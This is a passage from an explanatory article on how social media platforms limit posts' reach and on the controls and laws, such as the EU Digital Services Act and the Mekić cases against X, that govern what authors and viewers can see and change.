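Only the age limit excludes some strangers while leaving the post open to others. It depends on the platform having users' correct ages, and some users lie about theirs.

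### Hashtags and trial posts

TikTok and Instagram reportedly cut the maximum number of hashtags per post to five in 2025, Instagram in December, down from 30. A cap discourages people from pasting in long lists of popular tags. It also makes it harder to use tags to keep people away, as women on Xiaohongshu did with baby food, because an author who uses one of her five tags this way has only four left to attract the people she wants.

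Instagram's trial reels, introduced in December 2024, go first to people who don't follow the author. The author can look at the early figures and then share the reel with followers, or let Instagram share it automatically if it does well in the first three days. Followers may still see a trial reel before then, for instance if a friend sends it to them.

A singer can use a trial to find out whether strangers like a song before showing it to fans. For the nurse, a trial does the opposite of what she needs, because it hides the photo from the 200 people she knows about and shows it to people she doesn't, possibly including her manager.

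### A public post that some strangers don't get

The nurse might want to keep her profile public so that other nurses can find it, but not have her posts recommended to strangers. Instagram and TikTok let users ask not to have their account suggested to others, but their public posts can still appear in strangers' feeds. An unlisted YouTube video stays out of recommendations, but it doesn't appear in subscribers' feeds either.

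Or she might be happy to reach strangers as long as they don't work at her hospital. She would have to name the hospital's staff one by one to exclude them, the problem that led some Xiaohongshu users to ask for a button blocking all men.

Men could get around that button by changing their profiles, and an employer could use it to hide a job from women. A setting based on what people do on the app would avoid some of these problems. For example, the nurse could exclude everyone who follows her hospital's account, though that would miss a manager who doesn't follow it.

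Viewers have more control than people who post. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the five platforms most popular with American teenagers and found nine common types of control over what users see in their own feeds, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy considers even these controls quite limited.

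### Finding out that a platform has reduced a post's reach

Even after a user has chosen all her settings, she may lose viewers because the platform has restricted her post or account. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains why such a restriction is harder to notice than a deletion. When a platform removes a post, likes and comments stop completely, and the user can check by looking for the post on a friend's phone. When it lowers the post's ranking, views only fall, as they often do for other reasons.

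Anyone can check for removal from search by typing in the account's name and seeing whether it comes up. Researchers built tools such as Shadowban.eu that ran this test on Twitter accounts automatically.

Companies have promoted reduced distribution as a milder alternative to removal, especially for posts that don't clearly break a rule. Leerssen points out that the most debatable decisions therefore carry the least visible penalty.

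Instagram's Account Status page makes up for some of this and lets users ask for a review. The nurse can see there if Instagram has found a problem with her photo. If the page lists no problem, she has reason to stop looking for a banned word in her caption, but she still doesn't know why only forty people saw the photo. Instagram also decides what the page shows, so it may be incomplete.

Notices change what users can do. Before 2018, YouTube creators usually couldn't tell which of their videos could no longer earn advertising money. YouTube then began showing this for each video, and creators who compared the results complained of inconsistency and discrimination. Some moved to other platforms or asked viewers for donations.

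### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law on online services, requires a platform to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts the user's post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. In the final text (Council of the EU, 2022), these restrictions include removing a post, demoting it and limiting its visibility in other ways. The platform must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction starts.

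The statement must cover what the platform did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries. It must also give the facts behind the decision, say whether software detected the post or made the decision, identify the law or contract term involved, and explain how to contest the outcome.

Suppose X's software wrongly flags the nurse's photo as spam, and X stops showing it to people who don't follow her. If she lives in the EU, X must send her a statement explaining why. She has at least six months to complain to X free of charge, and X can't let software alone decide the complaint. She can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding, or go to court.

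The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means advertising spam. Leerssen considers the exception narrow, because plenty of spam is truthful and platforms can't easily check which messages are. A new account with no followers has the same right to reasons as one that is years old, so a platform can't protect its spam filters by notifying only established users.

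Techdirt, a technology blog, objects that Article 17 has taken away a tool platforms used for years to deal with trolls. The objection has some merit, since a troll who sells nothing falls outside the exception and still gets a notice. But Leerssen doubts that openness is as harmful as platforms suggest, because secrecy also spares them bad publicity.

### What X did to Danny Mekić's account

In July 2024, an Amsterdam court issued the first ruling on Article 17 and shadowbanning that Leerssen was aware of (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*, 2024). The case involved Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at Leiden University who had more than 20,000 followers on X and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account.

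In October 2023 Mekić criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. On 11 October he posted about a news report on opposition to the plan, and two days later a newspaper published his own article accusing the European Commission of misleading the public. Other users then told him they couldn't find him, according to Leiden University (2025).

According to the judgment of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X had stopped suggesting Mekić's account when people began typing his name to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and kept them out of the feeds of people who didn't follow him. His followers could still see his posts. The technology for the opt-out that the nurse might like, which would keep a public account's posts out of strangers' feeds, therefore already exists.

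Mekić emailed X on 13 October 2023. Two days later he got a standard reply that mentioned no restriction. X told the court that it had written again in November, explaining that automated systems look for posts associated with child sexual exploitation and may limit their reach, with safeguards to avoid catching journalists and researchers. X couldn't prove he had received this message. In January 2024, with the lawsuit under way, X's lawyers confirmed that his post of 11 October had triggered the restriction. X had since found that the post broke no rule and lifted the restriction.

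### What he claimed and what the court decided

Mekić represented himself, using an EU procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000.

| Claim | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X broke its agreement with him | Contract and consumer law | Granted, with $1.87 in compensation |
| X acted unlawfully by not giving reasons | DSA Article 17 | The court found a breach but refused to declare it formally |
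| X must now send a full statement of reasons | DSA Article 17 | Refused |
| X must give him a proper point of contact | DSA Article 12 | Granted, with a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000 |
| X must end the restriction and keep to the agreement | Contract | Refused, because the restriction had already ended |

The compensation equals about six days of his subscription.

X argued that it had kept to the contract because the account's main functions still worked and its terms allowed it to change or withdraw paid features at any time. The court held that X couldn't rely on those terms because they were unfair to consumers. It accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse images would justify a restriction, but Mekić hadn't posted any.

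X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it covers restrictions on specific posts, and X had restricted a whole account. The court replied that reducing the visibility of everything on an account also reduces the visibility of each post. X also said it couldn't be expected to explain every decision on such a large platform. The court rejected that too, because the DSA places extra duties on the largest platforms.

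It then found that X's reply of 15 October contained none of the required information. The November message would have been far too general to count even if it had arrived. The January letter gave the cause of the restriction but not its extent or how to contest it.

The court refused to declare a violation of Article 17, although Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that it "declared" violations of Articles 12 and 17. It refused because Mekić had learned the reasons by then and hadn't claimed any harm from the delay. It declined to order a new statement for much the same reason, and saw no need for X to tell him how to contest a decision he was already contesting in court.

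Those refusals make sense in a dispute between two parties, but they give platforms little incentive to comply. X explained itself only after Mekić sued, and because it had done so, it avoided an order under Article 17. A regulator could give platforms a stronger incentive, but the Dutch consumer and market authority declined his request to act against X in March 2025, partly because he already had a civil case under way.

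Other claims might cost a platform more. Leerssen mentions that a court awarded the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 because Meta had wrongly limited the visibility of his posts without telling him. That case began before the DSA applied and was based on privacy law.

### The second case, over X's internal notes

Mekić also used privacy law to find out what X had recorded about him. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to see the personal data a company holds on them. In July 2024 the Amsterdam court ordered X to give him more of his data or pay a penalty of €4,000 a day.

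The order covered notes from Guano, X's internal moderation system. X handed the notes over with large parts blacked out, saying those parts would reveal trade secrets. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). X appealed, and in the meantime the district court upheld penalty payments against it, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

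The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's reasons section by section. X couldn't explain how showing Mekić the adult-content labels on his account would help him get around its systems. The spam labels were few and partly out of date. The advertising labels recorded only a level of reliability and didn't reveal how the advertising system worked.

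The court sided with X on two points, letting it leave out employees' names, which Mekić didn't want anyway, and the exact times of automated actions. It accepted that exact times would show how quickly X's defences respond, which could help people who run bots, so X had to give only the day. Making a company say what harm each detail would do settles the conflict between secrecy and explanation more precisely than accepting or rejecting its whole claim to secrecy.

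In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice and security, told parliament that X had to comply with the ruling immediately. She saw the ruling as applying the existing right rather than reinterpreting it, but also as showing that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

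The right has limits. Mekić had also asked for any blacklists containing his name, but X denied having any. The lower court thought it reasonable to assume that they existed, but he couldn't prove it and didn't get them. The nurse would run into a different limit if she asked X why her photo did badly, because viewers' histories are their personal data, not hers.

### A restriction and a low score

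To Mekić, the restriction looked like strangers not responding, and a low ranking score would have looked similar. But Article 17 applies only when a platform thinks a post breaks the law or its terms. It doesn't cover the nurse's photo scoring zero for Viewer B, because that score doesn't mean X thinks she broke a rule.

Leerssen argues that regulators can define demotion as a change made *after* the system has calculated how relevant or engaging a post is. This is a reply to people who argue that demotion can't be a legal category, because every ranking puts some posts below others. For example, the nurse's photo gets a score of 0.25 for Viewer A through ordinary ranking. If X's spam filter then flags the photo and X halves the score to 0.125 (an invented penalty), the halving is a demotion.

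The definition works well for that example but not for everything in X's code. X also lowers the scores of posts from accounts a viewer doesn't follow. That is a change after scoring, but X makes it whether or not a post breaks the rules, so Article 17 probably doesn't require a notice. Predicted reports raise the opposite problem. If the model predicts that viewers will report the nurse's complaint, the post's score falls before any moderator or filter has judged it, and she gets no notice.

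A platform could therefore reduce the number of notices it has to send by relying more on the trained model to demote posts. But Article 17 applies however a restriction comes about, so a company that trained its model to push down posts that break its terms might still have to give reasons. An author would struggle to prove that this was why her post did badly. Leerssen acknowledges that rules about individual demotions don't cover the broader power to decide what a ranking system promotes. Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA deal with recommendation systems more generally, but from the viewer's side.

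### How complete the explanations are

Most of the evidence on whether platforms follow Article 17 comes from individual disputes, which overrepresent failures because people who get a clear explanation have less reason to sue. In August 2024 Leerssen saw "a serious lack of compliance" across the major platforms, citing many accounts by journalists and academics of users who didn't know whether a platform had restricted them. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured rate of non-compliance. The pole dancers had a similar but milder complaint, that Instagram's notices were unhelpful.

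According to Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?*, a law firm wrote to Meta on 20 May 2026 on behalf of two digital rights groups and a number of queer and cultural organisations whose accounts Meta had blocked. They asked which rule each of them had broken and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Article 17 already requires platforms to identify the rule and say whether they used automation. Owners of blocked accounts at least know that something has happened. If they couldn't get reasons, someone whose post merely reached fewer people is unlikely to get them either.

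The DSA also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, but restrictions that a platform never explained to anyone won't be in it. Around the time of the Amsterdam ruling, X was submitting only decisions that involved no automated detection or decision-making, although it had told the court that its automated systems had restricted Mekić.

To check properly, an auditor could draw a random sample of restrictions from the platform's own records and see how many of the affected users got a statement, how soon it came, and whether it contained everything Article 17 lists. Regulators, auditors and approved researchers can get the necessary access, Leerssen notes, and in 2024 the European Commission was already investigating how Facebook and Instagram handled notices about demoted political posts. Users can't search those records for restrictions nobody has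 told them about. Mekić found out only because other people searched for him, and their searches wouldn't have revealed a lowered ranking in strangers' feeds.

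## Topic preferences, feedback buttons and user-written feeds

A viewer who dislikes what a platform recommends can press a feedback button on a post, ask for more or less of a subject, or switch to a feed of accounts they follow. On a few services, viewers can write the feed's rules themselves. Platforms have added several such tools since December 2025, but most only adjust a ranking that still depends heavily on the viewer's behaviour.

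### From buttons to written requests

In October 2022, Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts in its feed. It has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and similar ones, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. If someone pressed "Show less" on the nurse's photo, Facebook would have to guess whether he wanted fewer posts about coffee, fewer hospital complaints or fewer posts from the nurse.

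Topic preferences let viewers specify a subject. TikTok's Manage Topics, launched in 2024, has sliders for broad subjects such as sports, travel and current affairs. In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that also catch related words, so a viewer who filters out "remodeling" gets fewer videos about "renovation" too, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

Instagram launched Your Algorithm in the United States in December 2025, at first only for Reels. It shows viewers an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram thinks interest them, and they can type in what they want more or less of. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and a change made in one place now applies to all three, according to later updates to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Viewers see a label such as "From Running"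 on posts that Instagram recommends because of one of these interests.

Since February 2026, viewers on Threads, Meta's text-based app, have been able to write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see. The app then adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In June, Threads added a private version named Your Algo.

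Facebook already let people add and remove topics, and in October 2026 it began letting them describe their preferences in their own words. It may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", and it says recommendations respond immediately (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

| Control | What the viewer does | What the company has disclosed about the effect |
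|---|---|---|
| TikTok Manage Topics | Moves a slider for each subject | Reduces a subject but doesn't eliminate it |
| Instagram Your Algorithm | Edits a list of topics | Changes Feed, Reels and Explore together |
| Threads Dear Algo | Writes a public post | Lasts three days |
| Threads Your Algo | Makes a private request | Lasts one, three or seven days |
| Facebook Your Algorithm | Edits a list or writes a request | Gives added interests extra weight for a limited period |

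### How a stated preference enters the ranking

The companies haven't published the formulas behind these controls, but Meta has described parts of its own. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, summarises a post on Meta's engineering blog that describes the extra weight Facebook gives to new interests. Meta also says it combines written instructions with the signals it already uses, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*.

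Unlike a filter, a lowered score reduces how much of a topic a viewer sees without removing it entirely. Suppose a viewer asks for less football, and the system halves the score of every football post. The best football post drops from 0.60 to 0.30, and another drops from 0.40 to 0.20 (these numbers are invented). If the nurse's photo scores 0.25 for this viewer, it now ranks above the second football post but still below the first.

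If he watches a few highlights anyway, the system predicts stronger reactions to football, and the best post's score before halving rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The halved score is then 0.40, up from 0.30 when he made the request. If the adjustment is temporary, the score returns to 0.80 when it ends, and he may reasonably conclude that the platform ignored him.

A filter would remove football posts before scoring, as X does with posts containing muted words. That would be more predictable, but only for posts the platform recognises as football. Classifying a post by topic can be hard. The nurse's photo is about coffee, nursing and a bad employer, and a viewer who wants less of one may want more of another.

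Platforms rely on behaviour partly because they have much more data about it. When it launched the Facebook buttons, Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, whereas "Show more" and "Show less" generated far fewer. Its engineers still had to train a model to predict people's preferences from the button presses. Such a model can estimate how someone would respond to a post even if he has never pressed either button on anything similar, so other viewers' presses may lower the nurse's photo in his feed too.

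Trattner, who studies news recommendation systems, objects to treating a user's clear instruction as just another signal. A person might read about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it, then lose interest when the results are reassuring. Even then, the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. The person can ask to see fewer of them, but can't tell how much activity afterwards would undo the request.

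Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but it immediately starts learning from their behaviour again, and a reset also discards interests they wanted to keep. Trattner wants platforms to let people suspend a single interest for a set time, and to keep it suspended even if they read one related article. Platforms could still treat "show less" as a looser request if they explained the difference.

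This proposal would make viewers' controls easier to predict, though it relies on the platform sorting posts into topics correctly. Trattner accepts that the platform will make mistakes and wants the interface to show how the platform has interpreted a request, so that the viewer can correct it.

### The request that Instagram left out

In June 2026, Mosseri showed new ways to reach Your Algorithm, including pulling down on the main feed and pressing buttons beneath each reel. The most popular comments on his post all asked for other changes. One user wanted the algorithm to "SHOW THE PPL WE FOLLOW", according to Ammon News' *Instagram is testing more ways to customize ‘Your Algorithm’* (2026). Hutchinson also noted in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) that the experiments didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

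When Your Algorithm reached the main feed that month, it let people choose only topics. They could ask for more posts about running or street style, but not for more from accounts they followed, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

Adding the option wouldn't be technically difficult. X already favours original posts from followed accounts, and a platform could let each viewer choose how strongly to favour them. A feed can give more weight to followed accounts and still be ranked, so Mosseri's argument that engagement and satisfaction fall when people switch recommendations off doesn't fully answer the request.

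Instagram has a separate feed of followed accounts in chronological order. In December 2026 it started letting American teenagers use a feed without recommendations for the home screen, Reels or both. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this feed the default, although the teenager can still open the algorithmic feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). American adults don't get this choice (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*).

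Meta made the change to settle a case in which states accused it of designing addictive products for children, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that the multistate settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion. Meta had a strong legal reason to offer teenagers the feed, so its existence is weak evidence of how many of them wanted it. It does show that Instagram can run without recommendations for some users while others keep them.

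Moy compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Most of these platforms let users intervene directly in personalisation, but they "vary widely" in how, so someone who has learned to manage one feed may not find the same control in another. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Moy also warns that outsiders know little about how platforms label content or how these tools change what people see.

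### Testing whether the controls work

People are poor judges of whether a feed control works, because they can't see the feed they would otherwise have had. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people an experimental feed with settings that either worked or behaved at random. People were more satisfied when the settings were present, whether or not they worked. When the feed didn't behave as expected, they often blamed themselves. So a platform can't show that a control works by reporting that its users like it.

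The largest independent test is Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?*, in which 22,722 volunteers shared data about their YouTube use through a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube feedback such as a dislike or "Not interested", or, in a comparison group, sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

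| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Without the comparison group, the buttons would have received credit for videos that YouTube would have stopped recommending anyway.

Mozilla called the controls' effect "meager" and said most unwanted videos still got through. That is fair for "Not interested", which reduced unwanted videos by 11%, less than its name suggests. "Don't recommend channel" worked much better, perhaps because YouTube can easily tell which channel a video comes from, though other channels can still cover the same subject. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they were probably unhappier with YouTube than most users. Alongside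 the experiment, Mozilla surveyed 2,757 of them about how much control they felt they had, and their answers are a poor guide to YouTube users in general for this reason. The volunteers' dissatisfaction matters less for the comparison between buttons.

YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. On that view, Mozilla judged the buttons by a standard YouTube never set. But someone who presses "Not interested" on a video about a war can't tell whether YouTube will apply it to that video, similar videos or all videos about the war. If YouTube means the button to apply narrowly, it should say so next to the button.

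A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic's recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of them from the home page on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

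The difference between 11% and 88% probably comes largely from the accounts. Mozilla's volunteers had real viewing histories and pressed the button when they chose to, while the automated accounts had a single recent interest and pressed it repeatedly. A persistent viewer may be able to get rid of a passing interest, such as the illness in Trattner's example, more easily than one built up over years. The experiments also used different measures, since one counted videos similar to a rejected video and the other counted videos on a topic.

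In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Making a control easier to find doesn't necessarily get more people to use it. In an experiment for Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025), an easier "Hide Post" tool led to more hidden posts, but no more participants used it, so it benefited only people who already wanted to hide posts.

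These experiments don't cover the topic lists and written requests of 2026, and Moy's warning suggests that there is little independent evidence about them. Trattner proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, compared with a suitable baseline.

Threads would be a convenient place to start because its requests last for a fixed time. A researcher could create pairs of accounts with the same history, ask for less football on one account in each pair for seven days, and compare the two feeds every day for a fortnight. If football posts fell on the first day but returned by the fourth, the request would have worn off early. If they stayed low into the second week, it would have lasted longer than its stated length. Researchers would need to repeat the test with accounts that kept watching football, because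 their behaviour would conflict with the request.

### Steering a feed through behaviour

Many viewers don't rely on the official controls. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, the 2025 study that reported a Xiaohongshu user's doubts about hashtags, drew on interviews with 34 people who used recommendation-driven platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Researchers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching a video to the end. The study adds a category in between, *intentional implicit feedback*, for ordinary actions that people take partly to influence their feeds. A man who searches for hiking routes so that hiking appears in his recommendations is giving this kind of feedback, even if he has no trip planned.

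The people interviewed used buttons and settings mainly to customise their feeds. They chose their behaviour deliberately for several purposes, especially to make recommendations more varied or more relevant. This makes sense if they thought the system responded more to what they did than to what they asked for, although interviews can't establish whether it did.

A platform can't easily distinguish a deliberate signal from an ordinary one. If a viewer lingers on the nurse's photo to show that he likes coffee, the system may record an interest in complaints about hospitals. It may then show the photo to people with similar habits, and the nurse would have no way to know that they saw it because one man was trying to improve his feed.

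### Feeds that users write or choose

Bluesky, a social network similar to X but much smaller, lets viewers choose who ranks the posts they see. It launched custom feeds in 2023. To create one, someone writes a rule, such as "all posts with the word *nursing*, newest first", and runs it on a server. Viewers can then add the feed to their app. When a viewer opens the feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from that server, fetches them, removes any from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and displays the rest. Other services let people build these feeds without writing code.

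A viewer can keep several of these feeds and switch between them. Some people choose a feed because they trust the person who runs it. This takes less effort than adjusting sliders, but it gives that person the same power over them that a platform's engineers usually have. If that person changes the rule, the feed changes for everyone who uses it.

MySky, released in September 2026, lets Bluesky users see how their feed works and change it. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), it comes from Jonathan Stray, who works on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University.

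*Bonsai* (El Malki and colleagues, 2025) is a research system that builds a feed from a written description. It turns the description into a plan, then finds sources, selects posts and ranks them. The user can inspect and change each stage. For example, a user might ask for research on sleep without wellness influencers, and could then check whether the plan had left out an account they wanted.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or hostile posts, and separated what they wanted to read from what they tended to click on. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and they wanted to see how the system worked before they trusted it. People willing to spend weeks on such a study are probably more patient than most, so the effort may be a bigger obstacle for other users.

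Written instructions are also hard to improve. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2025), Wang and colleagues had 37 people build filters by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Instructing the model gave the best results overall, but people had trouble refining their filters whichever method they used. Explaining why one sarcastic post should stay and another should go is much harder than writing "no rude posts".

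Custom feeds can also help authors, because some feed owners publish their rules. If the nurse knows that a feed includes every post containing the word "nursing", she can use the word to put her photo in the feed or omit it to keep the photo out. This gives her much more direct control over where her post appears than she has on X, where a caption only changes thousands of predictions. She still can't predict who will open the feed, and her manager may read it regularly.

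### Laws about the viewer's choice

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend and how users can change or influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. For each recommendation system, they must offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behaviour.

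Neither article requires a platform to offer topic controls or let people reset their recommendations, and Article 38 doesn't require a chronological feed. When people in the EU turn off personalisation on TikTok's For You page, they see videos that are popular where they live and around the world. That suits someone who doesn't want TikTok to analyse their habits, but not someone who wants to see only their friends' videos.

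The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. The feed was hard to find, and both apps returned people to the profiled feed after they closed and reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that this undermined users' freedom to choose. It gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to keep their choice in place, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed and argued that EU regulators, rather than individual national courts, should enforce the Digital Services Act.

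Meta's argument has some merit, since a company can't easily run its apps under 27 different interpretations of one law. But the ruling addressed a real gap, because a right to choose a feed doesn't by itself make the app keep that choice. A person who opens Instagram ten times a day and has to switch feeds each time will probably give up, and Meta could then cite low use as evidence that few people want the option.

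The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further for children. According to Trattner, they recommend that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors.

The US state of Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which would require platforms to give users accessible ways to state their preferences and would limit algorithms that ignore them, according to the newsletter article *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. The article says that a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, goes further by requiring platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that recommendations match what users have asked for.

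The model bill would prohibit a button that has almost no effect. But a regulator enforcing it would have to decide whether an 11% reduction in unwanted videos was reasonable, and a platform could argue that the viewer kept watching them. A law requiring platforms to publish tests with a comparison group would at least give the regulator data for that decision.

Other American measures offer an on-off choice. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill, would let people switch from an "opaque" algorithm, which uses their history, location and engagement, to an "input-transparent" one. In Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*, the journalist Adi Robertson notes that the bill wouldn't require platforms to explain their algorithms or offer a chronological feed. New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict personalised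 feeds for minors unless a parent consents. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Australia's government wants to make chronological feeds the default, and other countries may treat the move as a trial.

A default affects far more people than an optional setting, because most people never open the settings. A default can therefore also change who sees an author's posts, although none of these laws gives authors any say in that.

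### What viewers' choices do to an author's audience

Each viewer's controls change what that viewer sees, so viewers' combined choices can change who sees the nurse's photo. Suppose the photo normally reaches 60 of her 200 followers and 940 strangers, and then one in five people on the platform switches to a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

Of her 200 followers, 40 switch. Previously, 12 of those 40 would have seen the photo. If 24 of them now scroll far enough to find it, the photo reaches 72 followers in all, including 48 who didn't switch. It also reaches a fifth fewer strangers, or 752.

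| | Ranked feed for everyone | One in five switches |
|---|---|---|
| Followers who see the photo | 60 | 72 |
| Strangers who see the photo | 940 | 752 |
| Total | 1,000 | 824 |

These figures are invented, and they hold only if the platform changes nothing else. In this example, other people's settings could bring the nurse closer to the audience she imagined, since followers would make up almost 9% of her viewers instead of 6%. She might not enjoy the change, because she would mainly notice losing 176 views, which could also happen on any bad day. A singer trying to reach strangers would lose more and gain little.

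The effect also depends on what replaces the personalised feed. If the same people switched to TikTok's feed of popular videos, the nurse would probably lose nearly all of them as viewers, including followers, because a post with a thousand views isn't popular enough to appear there.

Topic preferences can work for or against a nurse who posts a complaint. Football fans who ask for less about hospitals take themselves out of her audience, and she probably won't miss them. A ward manager who asks for more about nursing becomes more likely to see the complaint. The nurse can't veto that request and won't know about it.

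A woman who posts selfies on Xiaohongshu can't use topic preferences, feedback buttons or user-written feeds to keep out people who want to find her. Her own topic preferences affect only her own feed. She might benefit if men asked to see fewer selfies, but the men who send abusive messages are among the least likely to ask. Meta's *User Control* describes Instagram's Limits feature, which lets users temporarily restrict interactions from certain groups of people but doesn't stop the ranking system from showing those people the user's posts.

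Dear Algo is an exception to the rule that authors can't see viewers' preferences, because people make their requests in public. The nurse could search Threads for requests to see more about nursing and learn that there was some demand. But she would find only the people willing to announce their interests, and since June they have been able to make the same request privately. Instagram users can also share their list of interests with their followers in a story.

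Instagram could tell authors more without identifying anyone. It already shows viewers which interest led it to recommend some posts. If it also gave the author totals, the nurse might learn that 300 people saw her photo because of an interest in coffee and 20 because of an interest in nursing. She would then know how the system had classified the photo, instead of guessing, and could write her next caption differently.
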